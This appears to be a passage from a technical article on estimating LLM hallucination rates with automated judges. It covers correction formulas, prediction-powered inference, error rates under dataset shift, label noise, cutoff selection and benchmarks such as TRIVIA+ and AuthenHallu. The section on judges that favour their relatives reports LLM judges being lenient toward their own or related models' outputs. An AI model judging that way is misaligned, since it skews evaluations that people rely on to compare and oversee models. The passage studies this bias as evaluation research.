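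Lee and colleagues calculated how accurate a judge must be for its corrected score to be more precise than a score from the same number of human labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% when half the outputs are hallucinated, and about 93% when 10% are. None of the seven judges they tested on human votes between pairs of chatbot answers met this standard, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

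Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, found much the same with newer models. They had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice exam questions. Only 6 of the 56 pairings needed fewer human labels than direct random checking, and none did on a second test with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as direct checking. About 81% of GPT-5.5's answers were correct, so accepting them all would have been almost as accurate. The same arithmetic applies to hallucination labels, although this study used exam answers.

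### Using both together

A judge can still save labels if it supplements people instead of replacing them. One family of methods, called prediction-powered inference, starts from the human rate in a random sample and adjusts for how unusual that sample was:

$$\hat r=h+\lambda\,(J_{\text{all}}-J_{\text{sample}}).$$

Here $h$ is the rate that people found in the sample, $J_{\text{all}}$ and $J_{\text{sample}}$ are the judge's rates for all outputs and for the sample, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the judge's rates get.

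Suppose people find hallucinations in 11% of 200 answers from the shop's assistant. The judge flagged 24% of those 200 but only 20% of all 10,000 answers, so the sample was probably a little worse than average. Correcting for this lowers the estimate from 11% to 7% with $\lambda=1$, as in the original method, or to 9.4% with $\lambda=0.4$.

For a judge with FaithJudge's error rates and a true hallucination rate of 10%, a weight of $\lambda=1$ would make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone. The best weight here is about 0.4, which improves precision as much as having a third more human labels. Newer versions of the method choose the weight from the data, but Choi and colleagues warn that choosing it from few labels adds uncertainty.

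Evaluators can also use the model's stated confidence to organise the sample. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by confidence and simulated labelling a random sample from each group. With 200 labels shared out in proportion to group size, the typical error in the model's estimated accuracy was 2.5 points, compared with about 2.8 for a plain random sample and 4.6 when every group received the same number of labels. The gain over a plain random sample is modest, but the method takes almost no extra effort and doesn't require the confidence figures to be accurate.

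### Error rates change with the data

The correction works only if the scorer's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the new outputs as on the labelled ones. Lee and colleagues show that the corrected figure then stays unbiased even if the hallucination rate changes. Prediction-powered inference doesn't work if the hallucination rate changes, so its human labels should come from the same batch of outputs as the scorer's labels.

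Sensitivity and specificity often change from one dataset to another. In Tamber and colleagues' comparison, Bespoke-MiniCheck had a balanced accuracy of 79–80% on three sets of summaries and 56% on the fourth. Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained a detector that was 91% accurate on HaluEval, the dataset it was trained on. When they tested it on biomedical claims, it labelled nearly all of them as hallucinated and was 35% accurate.

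A detector's F1 score can fall even if its error rates stay the same, because F1 is lower when hallucinations are rarer. On TRIVIA+, all the detectors had lower F1 scores for documents of more than 5,000 characters than for those under 1,000, but hallucinations made up 28% of answers about the long documents and 40% of those about the short ones. That difference alone would lower the F1 of a scorer with constant error rates by about 9 points. The LLM judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, lost 9 points. A trained detector lost 22, so its accuracy probably did get worse with length. Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately avoids this confusion.

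### Invented errors are easier to catch

The TRIVIA+ paper also tests how much a detector's score depends on where the errors came from. Its own dataset contains three models' answers to ordinary questions. To find more hallucinations, the researchers kept questions on which the largest model's answer shared few words with the reference answer, but left the answers unchanged. The documents average 9,300 characters, about seven times as long as those for RAGTruth's questions. An answer counts as unfaithful if any sentence in it is unfaithful.

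They trained a detector based on Mistral 7B separately for each dataset and compared it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge:

| Dataset | Errors | Trained detector, F1 | LLM judge, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Written on request | 99.6% | 82.5% |
| RAGTruth questions | Natural | 67.1% | 61.7% |
| TRIVIA+ | Natural | 66.3% | 69.4% |

The trained detector was almost perfect on HaluEval, where ChatGPT had written the errors to order, but it scored lower on natural errors. Differences in how common hallucinations were don't fully explain the drop, because the detector's AUROC, which doesn't depend on that, also fell from 99.9% to 87.1% on RAGTruth and 77.7% on TRIVIA+. The researchers chose its cutoffs on the test data, so the F1 scores are somewhat inflated. A buyer who saw only the HaluEval results would choose the trained detector, but the judge was slightly better on TRIVIA+.

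Chundru and Biswas's experiments suggest why HaluEval is so easy. They took their trained detector and removed the source text from the test items, leaving only the prompt and the response:

| Task | F1 with the source | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 97% | 96% |
| Dialogue | 82% | 79% |
| Summaries | 96% | 73% |

Half of the items are hallucinated, so flagging everything would score 67%. Without the source, the detector scored only slightly higher than that on summaries, as expected if judging them requires the source. On questions, it lost only one point. Chundru and Biswas think this is because false answers often contain implausible names or numbers. They take the overall drop as confirmation that the detector compares the text with its source. That is reasonable for summaries, but on questions a scorer can get 96% without checking the answers against the source.

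Any team can repeat this test by deleting the sources from its own labelled set and running the scorer again. If the score barely changes, the items contain clues that live answers may not have or, if the scorer is an LLM judge, its training data may have included the answers.

Inserted errors can show whether a scorer catches a particular kind of mistake, such as a changed date, but they are much less useful for estimating how many natural mistakes it will catch.

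### When the labels are wrong

TRIVIA+ then made some of its labels wrong on purpose, in four ways. The first flipped 15% of the labels at random. The second and third replaced labels with those of people who had disagreed with the majority. The second used all the dissenting labels of particular people, and the third picked dissenting labels at random. The fourth used labels from an LLM judge, which were 75% accurate.

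Testing detectors against the randomly flipped labels made them look 7 to 18 points less accurate than they were. Dissenting human labels had a smaller effect, of 1 to 7 points. The researchers suspect that dissenting labels mainly affect difficult answers, which the detectors often get wrong anyway, so some of the errors cancel out.

The LLM's labels were the most misleading, because they made bad detectors look good. A version of the judge with three worked examples in its prompt was 74% accurate against human labels, but 93% against the LLM's. The labels had apparently come from the same judge without the examples, so the 93% mostly measured how often the two versions agreed. A team can easily make this mistake if it saves money by having one LLM label the data used to test another.

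Noise in the *training* labels mattered less. It lowered the trained detector's F1 from 66% to 63–64%, and the judge with examples hardly changed.

### Choosing a cutoff

A scorer's false-alarm and miss rates apply to one cutoff. If the scorer outputs a probability, a team can raise the cutoff to reduce false alarms, but the scorer will then miss more hallucinations. The best scorer at one cutoff may not be the best at another.

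Judges that reason before they answer are a good example. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Lynx with and without its written reasoning. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 72% to 83%. But when they set the cutoff so that it flagged at most 1% of sound answers, it caught 35% of hallucinations with reasoning and 46% without. For 1,000 answers, 100 of them hallucinated, those rates would give:

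| Setting | Hallucinations caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, normal cutoff | 83 | 156 |
| Reasoning, strict cutoff | 35 | 9 |
| No reasoning, strict cutoff | 46 | 9 |

The cause seems to be overconfidence. As a model reasons, it tends to become nearly certain of its verdict, even when it is wrong. In a related test on harmful content, a model first gave a harmless prompt a 9% chance of being unsafe, then 99% by the end of its reasoning. No cutoff can separate a false alarm with a score that high from a real problem.

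The advantage of skipping the reasoning disappears if more false alarms are acceptable. At a 5% limit, Lynx caught slightly more with reasoning. The advantage also varies between datasets. On questions about COVID-19, QwQ-32B caught 71% with reasoning and 27% without at the 1% limit, and averaging the two scores raised this to 79%. Chegini and colleagues recommend that average as a general remedy, but it requires access to the probabilities of the verdict words. On the harmful-content tests, QwQ-32B's stated confidence was a poor substitute and caught nothing at the 1% limit on four of nine datasets, probably because the model chose among a few round numbers, which are too coarse for a precise cutoff.

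The models in this study are old, and newer judges may be better calibrated. Anyone who needs very few false alarms should still test both modes at the cutoff they intend to use. They should choose the cutoff on one set of labels and measure the error rates on another. They will need many sound answers, because even a scorer that flags none of 300 could have a true false-alarm rate as high as 1%.

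### Judges that favour their relatives

A judge's error rates can also depend on which model wrote the output. In the FACTS Grounding tests, judges were lenient towards their own outputs. They might also be lenient towards outputs from the same developer's other models, which may have similar tendencies and knowledge gaps.

Even a moderate bias can distort a comparison. Suppose two models each hallucinate in 10% of their answers, and one of them is from the same family as the judge. The judge catches 60% of that model's hallucinations and wrongly flags 8% of its sound answers. For the unrelated model, the figures are 80% and 13%. The judge will therefore flag about 13% of the related model's answers and 20% of the unrelated model's. Correcting both results with the same pair of error rates would still leave a gap, so a team that compares models needs labelled outputs from each of them.

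Choosing a judge from a third developer avoids the most obvious conflict, but judges from different developers can still make the same mistakes.

### Real conversations

Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) found shared mistakes when they tested judges on real conversations in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*. Their dataset, AuthenHallu, has 400 English conversations from 2023 between members of the public and 25 models, each with two questions and two replies. Three people labelled half of the conversations, with a kappa of 0.59, and one of them labelled the rest.

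Hallucinations appeared in 251 of the 800 replies (31%), and in 60% of the replies on maths and number problems. The definition was broad and included replies that don't fit the request. For example, when a user asked how to make amphetamines, the model described what the drug is, and this counted as a hallucination. About a third of the 251 were of this kind, so a team interested only in false statements would have labelled many of them differently.

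Six open models then judged the replies from memory, with no source or search. The best, Qwen-3-32B, had an F1 of 64%. Flagging every reply would have scored 48%, more than Mistral 7B's 38%. Majority votes among three or five models never beat Qwen-3-32B alone, which Ren and colleagues attribute to the models making the same mistakes.

Qwen-3-32B's results also show how an unreliable judge can produce an accurate total. It flagged 256 replies as hallucinated, close to the true count of 251, but 94 of those flags were wrong and it missed 89 hallucinated replies. The two kinds of error nearly cancelled out because almost a third of the replies were hallucinated. With the same error rates, it would report a rate of about 19% for a model that hallucinated in only 5% of its replies.
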